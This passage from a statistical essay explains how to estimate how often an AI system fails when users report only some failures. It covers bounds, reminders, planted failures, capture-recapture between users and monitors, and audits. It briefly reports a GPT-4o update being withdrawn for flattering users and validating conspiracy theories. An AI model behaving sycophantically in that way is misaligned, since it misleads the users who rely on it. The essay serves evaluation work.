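Sampling error adds further uncertainty, but much less than k does. With k fixed at 5, the likelihood interval of 8.8% to 11.3% for the failure rate among verdicts becomes about 1.9% to 2.5% for all outputs. If k could be anywhere from 2 to 10, the range is about 1.1% to 5.3% without sampling error and 1.0% to 6.0% with it, so collecting more verdicts of the same kind would barely narrow it.

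Molinari distinguishes sensitivity analysis, which starts from a model that gives a single answer and relaxes its more suspect assumptions, from Manski's approach, which starts with no assumptions and adds them. Both lead to the same formula in this example, but the starting point may affect what people report. Someone who starts at k = 1 may try 0.8 and 1.25 and call the estimate robust, whereas someone who starts with the full range of k needs a reason to exclude 10 and may not have one.

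### Comparisons between groups

The reporting ratio matters less for comparing failure rates than for estimating one. In the previous section's example, failures made up 20% of the verdicts on coding outputs and 5% of those on casual outputs, so the odds of failure among verdicts were 1/4 and 1/19. If k is the same for both kinds of output, dividing both odds by k doesn't change their ratio, and the odds of failure are 4.75 times as high for coding whatever k is. The failure rates themselves would be 20% and 5% if k is 1, but 4.8% and 1.0% if k is 5.

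This comparison requires only that coding users and casual users favor failures over good outputs to the same degree when they comment, even if one group comments more often. A company could compare two versions of a model in the same way, as long as the new version doesn't change what people choose to comment on.

Complaints alone still allow comparisons between groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find groups that a system harms more often than average. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users, which the investigator must know. It depends on the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, which is the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that the person is harmed. False reports count in the numerator. The same ratio within a group G is ρ_G.

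Their first result, Proposition 3.2, concerns relative risk, the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. By Bayes' rule, the group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. Each reporting rate is a rate of harm multiplied by a report-to-incidence ratio. So

(share of reports)/(share of users) = relative risk × (ρ_G/ρ).

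If the left side is at least β, and ρ_G is at most b times ρ, the relative risk is at least β/b. In the paper's example, no group has a report-to-incidence ratio more than 25% above the average, so b is 1.25. A group that is over-represented among reports by a factor of 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4.

In the running data, coding accounts for 10% of outputs but 200 of the 300 complaints, so it is over-represented by a factor of 6.7. If b is 2, the failure rate for coding is at least 3.3 times the average. But if CAR holds within each group, as the previous section supposed, b = 2 is slightly too low. Coding users would report 1% of their failures, 2.2 times the average of 0.46%, and the true relative risk would be 3.1, below that bound. The bound is guaranteed only if b is large enough, and we can't determine b from complaints alone.

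Proposition 3.4 turns over-representation into an absolute rate of harm. Let t be the probability that a harmed member of the group reports, and f the probability that an unharmed member does, both divided by the average reporting rate of the whole population. If h is the group's rate of harm, its reporting rate relative to the average is t·h + f·(1 − h). This equals its over-representation, which is at least β. Solving for h gives

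h ≥ (β − f)/(t − f), provided that t is greater than f.

With β = 1.5, f = 1 and t = 2, at least half of the group suffers harm. This result depends on a low value of t. When harm is rare and most reports are genuine, harmed people report at many times the average rate. In the running example, treating all the outputs as one group makes its over-representation 1. If there are no false reports, 3% of failures draw a report and the average reporting rate is 0.03%, then t is 100 and h is 1/100, or 1%. This is the equation p·r = 0.0003 in another form, so the investigator still has to know r.

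The relative-risk result is easier to use because the overall level of reporting cancels, so the investigator has to judge only how far each group's reporting departs from the average. But it doesn't determine the failure rates themselves, since a relative risk of 1.4 could mean 1.4% against 1%, or 14% against 10%.

Dai and colleagues tried their method on reports to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and ran a test after each new report, designed to keep the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group to at most 10%. With β set at 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later studies confirmed the elevated risk in young men. Dai and colleagues chose β = 2 by assuming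 that unharmed members of any group file reports at no more than twice the average rate. Exceeding that threshold therefore shows only that the group's risk is above zero, not how common myocarditis was.

They also tested the method on US mortgage applications from 2019, where they could calculate the true rates of harm from the records. They defined harm as a lender refusing someone with a healthy ratio of debt to income. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and simulated reports under three assumptions about which rejected applicants complain. The table gives averages over 100 random orderings of the reports, using the same kind of test as above.

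| Who is most likely to complain | Largest ρ_G/ρ | Reports before first alarm (β = 1.2) | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm (β = 1.8) | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in good financial health | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants equally | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants in poor financial health | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

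The method worked better than Proposition 3.2 guarantees. With β = 1.2 and b = 1.4, the proposition guarantees a relative risk of only 0.86, which is no evidence of elevated harm. Even β = 1.8 guarantees an elevated risk only in the first row. The flagged groups still had high risks, partly because the group with the most extreme reporting habits needn't be the one the test flags. But a faster version of the test, run with β = 1.6 while applicants in poor financial health complained most, stopped after an average of 271 reports and flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.05, barely above normal.

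Reports can also reveal a problem in an AI system without anyone estimating a rate. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, recount how OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, about a week after release, when users complained online that it flattered them and validated conspiracy theories. They also describe an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts about using it for therapy or companionship became more common after GPT-4o first appeared. They say that such posts cannot establish absolute prevalence, especially without data on actual use.

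### Whether bounds waste information

Jaeger objects that bounds are "unnecessarily weak". He criticizes a method he calls conservative inference, which fills in the missing values in every possible way, fits a model to each completed data set, and reports all the resulting estimates, regardless of how likely each completion is. He argues that the data can make some reporting mechanisms more likely than others, even if the investigator assumed nothing about the mechanism beforehand.

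He uses the earlier example of code and prose. Conservative inference gives the whole range from 15% to 60%, or in some versions its midpoint, 37.5%, although the likelihood peaks at the true rate of 20%.

He also ran experiments with two standard Bayesian networks, which are models of how variables depend on one another. One network had 8 variables and the other had 37. He generated 13 incomplete data sets of 1,000 cases each, filled the gaps in each at random ten times, and used the resulting estimates as starting points in a search for higher likelihood. The search brought the estimates consistently and substantially closer to the truth in all five data sets from the larger network and at least three of the eight from the smaller one, but made them worse in one of those eight.

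This extra information comes from the model. With a saturated model the likelihood is flat across the whole range, and in the example with code and prose only the independence assumption narrows the estimate to 20%. In the experiments, Jaeger supplied the correct structure of the network that had generated the data, which an investigator studying real AI failures does not have.

But his objection does identify a fault in conservative inference. The method assumes independence each time it fits the model, then keeps completions that contradict independence, such as the one in which every code output fails and only a fifth of the prose outputs do. Molinari defines the range more strictly, as the values that can reproduce the observed frequencies *given* the assumptions. Under independence, 20% is the only such value, so her definition gives the same answer as Jaeger's. Molinari would report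 15% to 60% first, and then 20% for readers who accept that code and prose fail equally often.

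## The case for using a second source or a reference group

The assumption that code and prose fail equally often was enough to determine the failure rate, without any assumption about how users report. Other methods also make the estimate more precise by adding information from outside the reports: a fully checked group of outputs, failures the investigator already knows about, a second source of reports, or repeated reports of one failure. Each method needs an assumption about the added information, and the estimate can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

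### A reference group with complete verdicts

Jaeger's numbers for code and prose also fit a company that delivers half its outputs through a reviewed channel, where staff check everything, and half through an ordinary channel, where users report only failures. Staff judge 10% of all outputs to be failures and 40% to be good. Users report another 5% of all outputs as failures and say nothing about the remaining 45%.

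An investigator who sees only these four shares can reach very different conclusions depending on whether she assumes CAR and whether she assumes both channels fail at the same rate.

| Same failure rate in both channels? | CAR? | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not assumed | Not assumed | 15% to 60% |
| Not assumed | Assumed | 60% |
| Assumed | Assumed | 27.3% |
| Assumed | Not assumed | 20% (the true rate) |

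CAR alone gives 60% because the ordinary channel has produced only complaints, so all of its silent outputs count as failures. If the investigator also assumes a common failure rate p, the face-value likelihood for every 100 outputs is p¹⁵ × (1 − p)⁴⁰, which peaks at 15/55, or 27.3%. The ordinary channel's five complaints raise this estimate because no favorable reports from that channel offset them. Dropping CAR gives the right answer, and Jaeger notes that a likelihood test on a large sample would give evidence against CAR here.

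If the channels share a failure rate p, then p must lie within the range that each channel allows by itself. In the ordinary channel, at least 5 of every 50 outputs fail and possibly all of them do, so the range is 10% to 100%. In the reviewed channel, exactly 10 of every 50 fail, so this channel alone fixes p at 20%. If the staff had skipped a tenth of their outputs, both good and bad, the reviewed channel would show 9 failures, 36 good outputs and 5 silences, and its range would be 18% to 28%.

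Whether the two channels fail equally often depends on how outputs end up in them. If the reviewed channel serves corporate customers with simple requests, the ordinary channel may fail at 30%, and its users may complain about a third of failures instead of half. All four shares would be the same, but the overall failure rate would be 25%. The company can rule out such a difference in failure rates by assigning outputs to the channels at random, which makes the reviewed channel a random audit.

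### Randomized reminders

Reminding some users to leave feedback takes much less work than checking every output in a channel. Suppose a company shows a reminder under a random half of two million outputs. The million without a reminder receive the usual 300 failure verdicts and 2,700 good ones. The million with a reminder receive 800 failure verdicts and 12,200 good ones.

Because the outputs were assigned at random, the two halves fail at the same rate, apart from chance. But verdicts are far from complete in both halves. The outputs without a reminder allow any failure rate from 0.03% to 99.73%, and those with one allow any rate from 0.08% to 98.78%. The second range lies inside the first, so the reminder narrows the possible range by only 1 percentage point.

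The failure rate is still not determined because there are more unknowns than equations. Each half supplies two equations, one for failure verdicts and one for good verdicts, which makes four. There are five unknowns: the common failure rate p, and two reporting probabilities, r and s, for each half. A third version of the reminder would add two equations and two unknowns, so there would still be one equation too few. The range for p shrinks to a point only if some version gets a verdict on every failure and some version, possibly the same one, gets a verdict on every good output.

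We can get the missing equation by assuming that the reminder raises the chance of a verdict by the same number of percentage points for failures and for good outputs. The extra verdicts then come from a fair sample of outputs, even if the original ones did not. There are 500 extra failure verdicts and 9,500 extra good ones, so the estimated failure rate is 500/10,000, or 5%, half the CAR estimate from the original verdicts. This assumption may be easier to defend than CAR for spontaneous feedback, because a reminder reaches people who had no strong feelings about the output. It still fails if people who missed a mistake respond with a thumbs-up, which is a false report. If the reminder multiplies r and s by a common factor, the failure share among verdicts stays the same and the experiment only narrows the range slightly.

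### Learning from positive and unlabeled data

With one-sided reports, the counts give p·r = 0.0003, where p is the failure rate and r is the probability that a failure is reported. An investigator who knew r could divide 0.0003 by it to get p.

Machine-learning researchers study this as learning from positive and unlabeled data. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) give the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed, but a patient without a diagnosis isn't necessarily healthy. For AI outputs, the positives are failures and the unlabeled cases are the outputs that no one reported.

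Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, formalized the assumption behind most of this research, which they call "selected completely at random". Under it, every failure has the same probability c of being reported, whatever its features. (Their c is the r of the earlier sections, now assumed constant.) This differs from CAR, which concerns silence after both failures and good outputs. Here good outputs are never reported, and the assumption is only about how the probability of a report compares among failures.

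Write x for the recorded features of an output. Since only failures draw reports,

P(report, given x) = P(fail, given x) × c.

An investigator can train an ordinary classifier to predict which outputs draw complaints, then divide its predictions by c to get the probability of failure. Without knowing c, she can still rank outputs by how likely they are to have failed, which helps her decide which to inspect, but she can't estimate how many failed.

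Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's predictions over cases known to be positive. In a simulation with 500 positives, 1,000 negatives and labels on a fifth of the positives, they used just 20 labeled cases and estimated c at 19.3%, close to the true 20%. Their proof that the average equals c assumes that the features of each labeled case are enough to make it certain to be positive, so that P(fail, given x) is 1.

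AI failures rarely meet that condition. In the earlier example, a company's casual outputs fail 5% of the time and its coding outputs fail 20% of the time, for an overall rate of 6.5%. If users report the same share of failures in both groups, and the classifier's only input is an output's group, the average prediction over reported failures is about 0.096 times c, because even in the coding group only one output in five fails. Dividing the share of outputs reported as failures by this average gives an estimated failure rate of 68%, about ten times the true rate, even though the reporting assumption holds exactly.

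Bekker and Davis list weaker conditions that would still determine c. One is an anchor set, a group of cases that are all positive. For a coding assistant, this could be code that doesn't compile. The company can find such outputs without relying on complaints, then count how many drew one. If 150 of 10,000 did, c is 1.5%. But users notice a compiler error immediately and may overlook a subtle bug for months, so the average failure probably draws fewer reports than an anchor does.

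### When reporting depends on the features

Later work allows the reporting probability e(x) to vary. Bekker and Davis point out that whether a patient sees a doctor depends on the severity of her symptoms and her socioeconomic status. They also describe a version in which positives that resemble negatives are less likely to be labeled. This version fits AI failures naturally, since users miss wrong answers that look correct.

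This more realistic model again makes the failure rate impossible to identify. As *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) explains, the likelihood contains e(x) and the failure probability p(x) only as a product. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the likelihood unchanged, and so does swapping them. A group with few complaints may therefore have few failures, or its users may rarely report them.

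Two proposals for separating e(x) from p(x) show how much has to be assumed:

- *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) assumes that reporting depends on only some of the features, and that the remaining features sometimes make failure certain. If reporting depended only on whether a user pays, the company would need outputs that had certainly failed among both paying and free users.
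- Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, assume that e(x) and p(x) both follow logistic curves, the S-shaped curves of standard regression, and prove that the parameters are then identifiable. Half of a logistic curve is not another logistic curve, which blocks the trade between doubling and halving.

In the second proposal, the estimated failure rate depends entirely on the mathematical form assumed for the curves. Nothing about users makes their reporting follow a logistic curve, and a slightly different curve could fit the complaints equally well but imply a different failure rate. The two curves can also still be swapped, so the investigator needs some other reason to decide which describes failures and which describes reporting.

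### Planted failures

A company can also measure r by planting failures. It inserts outputs that it knows are wrong and counts how many draw a report. If users report 1.5% of the planted failures and 0.03% of all outputs in ordinary use, then

p = 0.03% / 1.5% = 2%.

In the running example, that means 20,000 failures, of which 19,700 went unreported. The calculation doesn't require good verdicts or the assumption that people comment on failures and successes at the same rate.

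The planted sample has to be fairly large. If the 1.5% reporting rate came from 30 reports on 2,000 planted failures, Fisher's one-fifteenth cutoff gives a range of about 0.95% to 2.2% for the reporting rate, and so about 1.3% to 3.2% for the failure rate. Planting more failures would narrow these ranges but show more users wrong answers. A company can't responsibly show users harmful failures, such as dangerous medical advice, though it can safely plant them in the stream that a monitor reads.

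Planting more failures would not help if they differ from real ones. An engineer who writes a wrong answer tends to write one that she can recognize as wrong, and users may recognize it too. If planted failures are more likely to be reported than real ones, the estimated failure rate is too low by the same factor. For example, if real failures are a third as likely to be reported as planted ones, an estimate of 2% corresponds to a true rate of 6%.

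Sorting failures by kind reduces this problem. Suppose half of the planted failures were blatant and half subtle, and that users reported 2.5% of the blatant ones and 0.5% of the subtle ones, which averages to 1.5%. Of the company's 300 real complaints, 200 are about blatant failures and 100 about subtle ones. Dividing each count by its reporting rate gives an estimated 200/0.025 = 8,000 blatant failures and 100/0.005 = 20,000 subtle ones, for a total of 28,000 and a failure rate of 2.8%. The company must plant every kind of failure that occurs, and the planted subtle failures must be about as subtle as real ones, but it doesn't need to know the mix of unreported failures in advance.

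Bekker and Davis describe a similar technique, in which researchers hide some labeled positives, called spies, among the unlabeled cases. They train a classifier that treats all unlabeled cases as negative, and then accept as truly negative only those that score below every spy. With AI failures, because the spies come from the labeled positives, they would resemble the failures that users report and may be poor guides to the ones that users miss.

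### Overlapping reports

A second source of reports can serve the same purpose as planted failures, and nobody has to invent any. Suppose users find 400 failures and a monitor finds 600, with 60 in both lists. Users found 60 of the monitor's 600, or 10%. If they also found 10% of all failures, the total is 4,000.

Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, give the standard derivation. Let N be the total number of failures, and let u and m be the probabilities that users and the monitor find any given one. If the two are independent, the expected counts are

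N·u = 400, N·m = 600, N·u·m = 60.

With 400 failures in one source, 600 in the other and 60 in both, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is N = 400 × 600/60 = 4,000. The two sources contain 940 different failures, so an estimated 3,060 are in neither.

Besides independence, the derivation assumes a fixed population, equal chances of capture for all its members, and no mistakes in matching the lists. Matching is easy when both sources give an output's log number, but much harder when one source is a news story. False reports can also inflate the estimate. If 150 of the monitor's 600 flags were wrong and none of those were in the overlap, the correct estimate would be 400 × 450/60, or 3,000 failures, rather than 4,000.

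Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure dependence with an odds ratio. In this example, it is the odds that the monitor catches a failure users reported, divided by the odds that it catches one they didn't report. Users alone found 340 failures and the monitor alone found 540, so

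missed by both = odds ratio × 340 × 540/60 = odds ratio × 3,060.

| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1,020 | 1,960 |
| 1 (independence) | 3,060 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 9,180 | 10,120 |
| 10 | 30,600 | 31,540 |

Every row fits the 940 known failures equally well. Sun and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the sources to choose a range of odds ratios, then reporting the corresponding range of totals. An investigator who accepts any ratio from 1 to 3 would report between 3,060 and 9,180 missed failures, with an allowance for sampling error.

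Positive dependence is common because some cases are easier for everyone to find. Sun and colleagues cite cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital discharge records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. AI failures can behave in the same way, even when users and the monitor work separately:

| | Blatant failures | Subtle failures | All failures together |
|---|---|---|---|
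| Found by users | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Found by the monitor | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Found by both | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Lincoln-Petersen estimate | 400 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

If the two sources are independent within each kind of failure, there are 10,400 failures, not 4,000. Fifty of the 60 matches come from the small group of blatant failures, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. The investigator can correct for this by estimating each kind separately. Unlike the adjustment for features under CAR, this requires her to classify only the failures that somebody found. Differences that she can't see or didn't record still bias the result.

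Dependence can also be negative. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) considers lists that cover different parts of a population, such as two regions. If users mostly report bad conversations while the monitor mostly scans code, few failures will appear in both lists and the estimate will be too high. To address this, the paper assumes independence only among cases with the same recorded features.

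Research on automated detectors suggests that positive dependence can be strong. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) combines several detectors to estimate how many web pages contain AI-written text. Its model assumes that the detectors err independently, given whether a human or an AI wrote the text. This assumption held up on human text, but the detectors tended to miss the same AI passages, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.18 on two test sets, which biases the model's estimates of AI text downward.

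Two detectors from the same developer were far more alike. The newer one missed 36% of the AI texts that the older one had missed, but only 4% of those the older one had caught, an odds ratio of about 13.5. Two AI monitors with a similar odds ratio and the counts above would have missed about 41,000 failures instead of 3,060. The researchers left the newer detector out of their model. A company that trains its monitor on past user complaints should also expect dependence between the monitor and user reports, because it has taught the monitor to find what users already find.

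An overlap estimate can still serve as a lower limit when the sources are positively dependent. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) recounts how Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web in 1998 from the overlap among six search engines. Lawrence and Giles knew that the engines tended to find the same pages, so they presented their figure as a minimum. A 2004 reanalysis that allowed some pages to be easier to find than others gave an estimate about two and a half times as large.

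### Three or more sources

With a third source, such as support tickets, the investigator no longer has to assume that users and the monitor detect failures independently. Among failures that appear in the tickets, she can count those that users and the monitor both missed, so she can measure the odds ratio between the two sources. Among failures absent from the tickets, the number that both missed is unknown, but she can solve for it if she assumes that the odds ratio is the same as among failures in the tickets.

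Write n with three digits for the sources that found a failure, so that n₁₁₀ is the number found by the first two and not the third. Setting the two odds ratios equal gives

n₀₀₀ = (n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁ × n₁₁₁)/(n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁).

Statisticians call this assumption "no highest-order interaction". It allows any two sources to depend on each other but rules out an additional effect involving all three. If the odds ratio is twice as high among failures absent from the tickets as among those present, the true number missed is twice the estimate.

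No amount of data can test this assumption, because a test would require the missing count. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) quotes the statistician Stephen Fienberg's 1972 warning about extending a model from observed to unobserved individuals: "We have no way of checking this assumption." The paper shows that models can fit the observed lists identically and give arbitrarily different totals. K sources produce 2^K − 1 counts, one for each combination that includes at least one source, and the model has one more unknown than that. Adding a fourth or fifth source therefore changes the assumption but does not remove the need for one.

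Analysts often drop additional interactions to make the estimate less noisy. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues separate this step from the identifying assumption, because the data can show that the dropped interactions were needed. They object that researchers frequently compare models that differ in both respects and choose the one that fits best, although fit is no evidence that the identifying assumption is true. They advise investigators who can't justify any such assumption for their sources to publish no estimate. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) offers a less drastic alternative, which is to limit the size of the highest-order interaction and report the resulting interval.

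Noise is a serious problem by itself. Sun and colleagues introduce their notation with an example population of 100 people, of whom three samples find 51 and miss 49. Applying the formula to their counts gives an estimate of 74 missed people. The denominator includes a group of only two people, and if that group had contained three, the estimate would have been 49. Even when there are many AI incident reports, they often overlap as little as this.

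Dulce Rubio and colleagues applied the three-list assumption to deaths in the Gaza Strip between October 7, 2023, and June 30, 2024. They estimated 59,441 deaths (95% confidence interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 26% above the official count. Their estimate was roughly 10% lower than earlier ones, which had filled in missing details about the victims before combining the lists. The new method instead assumes that those details are missing at random, given what the lists do record. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for the possibility that all three lists tended to miss the same deaths more than the model allows.

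### When one source is a random sample

Two sources are guaranteed to be independent if one of them is a random sample, because the sampling doesn't depend on how users choose to report. Paris and colleagues make this argument about web archives. Each page in an archive has the same chance of appearing in a random sample of the web, however the archive chose its pages, so the overlap shows what share of the web the archive covers.

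Epidemiologists use a version called the anchor stream design. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to breast cancer recurrence around Atlanta. One source is hospital reports of recurrence, which, like a file of complaints, include only positive cases. For the other, abstractors checked the medical records of a random sample of 200 patients for recurrences. Doerfler and colleagues assume that both sources classify patients correctly.

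For an AI system, suppose users have reported 400 failures, and reviewers check a random 5% of all outputs. They find 200 failures, 15 of which users had reported. Lincoln-Petersen gives 400 × 200/15, or about 5,300 failures, but a chance difference of five matches would have changed this to 4,000. Doerfler and colleagues prefer estimators that also use the known size of the sample. The simplest of these counts the 400 known failures once and scales up only the 185 that were new:

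400 + 185/0.05 = 4,100.

With 20 matches, the estimate would be 4,000, so chance variation in the number of matches hardly affects it. The investigator could make an estimate from the random sample alone, but the complaints already account for 400 failures, so only the rest have to be estimated.

### Repeated reports of the same failure

When several people report the same problem, the duplicate reports within a single source can sometimes serve as a second source. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use duplicates to study how residents report fallen trees and other problems to city governments. A neighborhood with few reports may have few problems or residents who are reluctant to report them, and they prove that an investigator who discards duplicates can't use the reports to tell these explanations apart.

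With duplicates, the first report establishes that the problem exists. From then on the investigator knows that people could report it, and she can count how often they do. Liu and colleagues assume that reports of a problem arrive at a constant average rate, independently of each other (a Poisson process). Their basic estimate of the rate is

(number of reports after the first)/(total time observed after the first report).

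Leaving out the first report is essential, because only problems with at least one report enter the data. The stopping time also matters, because an investigator who stopped watching just before the second report would always count zero duplicates. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate remains valid if the stopping time depends on the reporting rate only through the reports that have already arrived, as it may when an inspector responds to repeated calls.

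Suppose a company's help page shows customers a wrong AI-written answer until someone corrects it. Customers have reported 100 such answers. Over the days after those first reports, which total 650 across all the answers, customers sent 130 more reports, or 0.2 per answer per day. The average wait for a first report is then five days. If each wrong answer stays up for ten days, the chance that nobody reports it is e⁻², about 13.5%. We would therefore estimate that there were about 16 other wrong answers that nobody reported. This last step requires knowing how long wrong answers stay up, including the unreported ones. Liu and colleagues mainly estimate reporting delays, which doesn't require that information.

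The researchers applied the method to reports about street trees in New York and several kinds of street and water problem in Chicago. Residents reported problems faster when they were more hazardous. After the researchers adjusted for the type of problem, reports still arrived about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. New York's parks department supplied anonymous caller identities so they could remove repeat calls by the same person. They also checked their estimates using storms, because they knew roughly when the damage occurred.

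The method assumes that reported and unreported problems of the same type have the same reporting rate. If half of the wrong answers on the help page are obvious to customers and customers can't detect the other half, duplicate reports come only from the obvious half. The estimated reporting rate is then too high for wrong answers in general, because the calculation leaves out the undetectable ones. A first report can also change whether other people report the problem, by starting an online pile-on or convincing them that someone else has dealt with it.

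Usually only one person sees a private conversation with a chatbot, so its failures don't produce duplicate reports. The method suits failures that many people encounter, such as a wrong answer on a public page or a fault that recurs whenever someone makes a particular request.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has reported

An investigator who groups failures by kind can also use repeats to estimate how much variety she has yet to see. Suppose 300 genuine failure reports are sorted into kinds, such as invented citations and wrong dates, and 12 of these kinds appear exactly once. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes an upper limit on the chance that the next encounter involves a kind nobody has reported. It divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of reports, which here gives 12/300,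 or 4%.

The formula comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing. If we remove one report at random from the 300, there is a 12/300 chance that it is the only report of its kind and so would have looked new to someone who had read the other 299. The formula therefore estimates the chance that the next report will be of a new kind after 299 reports, which is on average slightly higher than the chance after 300.

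The estimate is at least as high as the true chance on average, but not in every sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the mean true chance was 27.7%, but the estimate reached or exceeded the true chance in only 53% of the samples. A developer who treated the estimate from one such sample as a safe limit would be wrong almost half the time. With 100 encounters, the estimate reached or exceeded the true chance in 89% of the samples.

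The 4% concerns undiscovered *kinds* of failure, not the number of unreported failures. A million users could receive invented citations, a kind of failure the company has known about for years, and only a handful could report them. The 4% would be the same whether 9,700 or 99,700 failures had gone unreported.

It also requires that the reports represent what users encounter. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest automatic records of how many users each defect affects, and warn against curated lists with one entry per defect. Voluntary complaints can also be unrepresentative. If users never notice a certain kind of failure, it won't appear among the complaints, and the estimated chance of encountering an undiscovered kind can fall to zero while users still encounter that one every day.

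## The case for auditing unreported outputs

An audit can find failures that no user noticed and that therefore never appear in complaints. The investigator draws a random sample of the unreported outputs and checks each one. Because she chose the sample herself, she knows how the outputs were selected, so her calculation doesn't need the reporting probabilities r and s, which the other approaches have to assume, bound or measure indirectly.

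### Random audits

If verdicts are correct, the overall failure rate p is the share of outputs reported as failures plus q times the unreported share, where q is the failure rate among unreported outputs. The audit estimates q directly.

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen silent outputs and find 60 failures. Then q is about 2%, and

p = 0.0003 + 0.997 × 0.02 = 2.0%.

The standard error of q is √(0.02 × 0.98/3,000), or about 0.26 percentage points. The 95% interval for p is therefore roughly 1.5% to 2.5%, or about 15,000 to 25,000 unreported failures. Without the audit or any assumptions, p could have been anywhere from 0.03% to 99.73%.

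The audit works because it makes coarsening at random true by design. Each silent output had the same chance of selection, 3,000 in 997,000, whether or not it had failed. The interval barely depends on how many outputs the system produced, so 3,000 checks would be almost as informative about a billion outputs as about a million. Because the investigator picks outputs one at a time, it doesn't matter that user reports come in clumps.

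An audit also shows how much more often users report failures than comment on good outputs. If about 20,200 outputs failed, users reported 1.5% of the failures and commented on 0.28% of the good outputs, so the reporting ratio k is about 5.4. In that case, the CAR estimate of 10% was five times too high. Between audits, the company could use k to interpret new verdicts, as long as users' reporting habits don't change.

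### When failures are rare

Random audits require more reviewing when failures are rare, because their relative precision depends on how many failures the reviewers find. With 60 failures, the margin of error is about a quarter of the estimate. If one unreported output in 5,000 failed, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 to find 60 failures. In a sample of 3,000, they would more likely than not find none.

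Unreported outputs may still include failures even if an audit of 3,000 of them finds none. If their failure rate is q, the probability of finding no failures is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%. That value is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three, the limit after n checks without a failure is about 3/n.

Even if reviewers find no failures in an audit of 3,000 outputs, there could therefore still be about 1,000 unreported failures, more than three times the number that users reported. That many may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy phrasing, but not if they encourage self-harm. Reviewers would need to check 300,000 outputs without finding a failure to lower the limit on the failure rate to one in 100,000.

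### Sampling by risk score

Reviewers can find more failures for the same effort by checking suspicious outputs more often. A monitor gives each silent output a risk score, and the investigator samples high scores at a higher rate. She then corrects for this by weighting each output by the inverse of its selection probability. If output j had probability π_j of selection, she counts it as 1/π_j outputs:

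estimated failures = Σ 1/π_j, over the failures that the audit finds.

A failed output enters the sum with probability π_j and then contributes 1/π_j, so on average it contributes 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how poor the risk score is, as long as every output has some chance of selection.

Suppose the monitor divides the 997,000 silent outputs into two groups.

| | High risk | Low risk | All |
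|---|---|---|---|
| Silent outputs | 47,000 | 950,000 | 997,000 |
| Outputs audited | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Outputs that each one represents | 47 | 475 | |
| Failures found | 300 | 12 | 312 |
| Estimated failures | 14,100 | 5,700 | 19,800 |

The 95% interval is about 16,300 to 23,300 unreported failures. A simple random audit would have needed about twice as many checks to be as precise. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 12 low-risk failures, each of which adds 475 to the total. An investigator who audited only the high-risk group would have missed 5,700 failures and had no sign that they existed.

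Pinterest has used this kind of sampling daily for over a year, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The company uses it to estimate the share of each day's views that went to content violating a given policy. User reports can't provide this estimate because many harms go unreported and some users seek out the violating content. Across policies, the measured share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

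Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times its risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps even the safest-looking items eligible, and items without a score get a typical score. A language model then labels the sampled items using a written policy. The risk score affects which items are sampled, not how the model labels them.

In three policy areas, the share of violating items in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's weekly average. It keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

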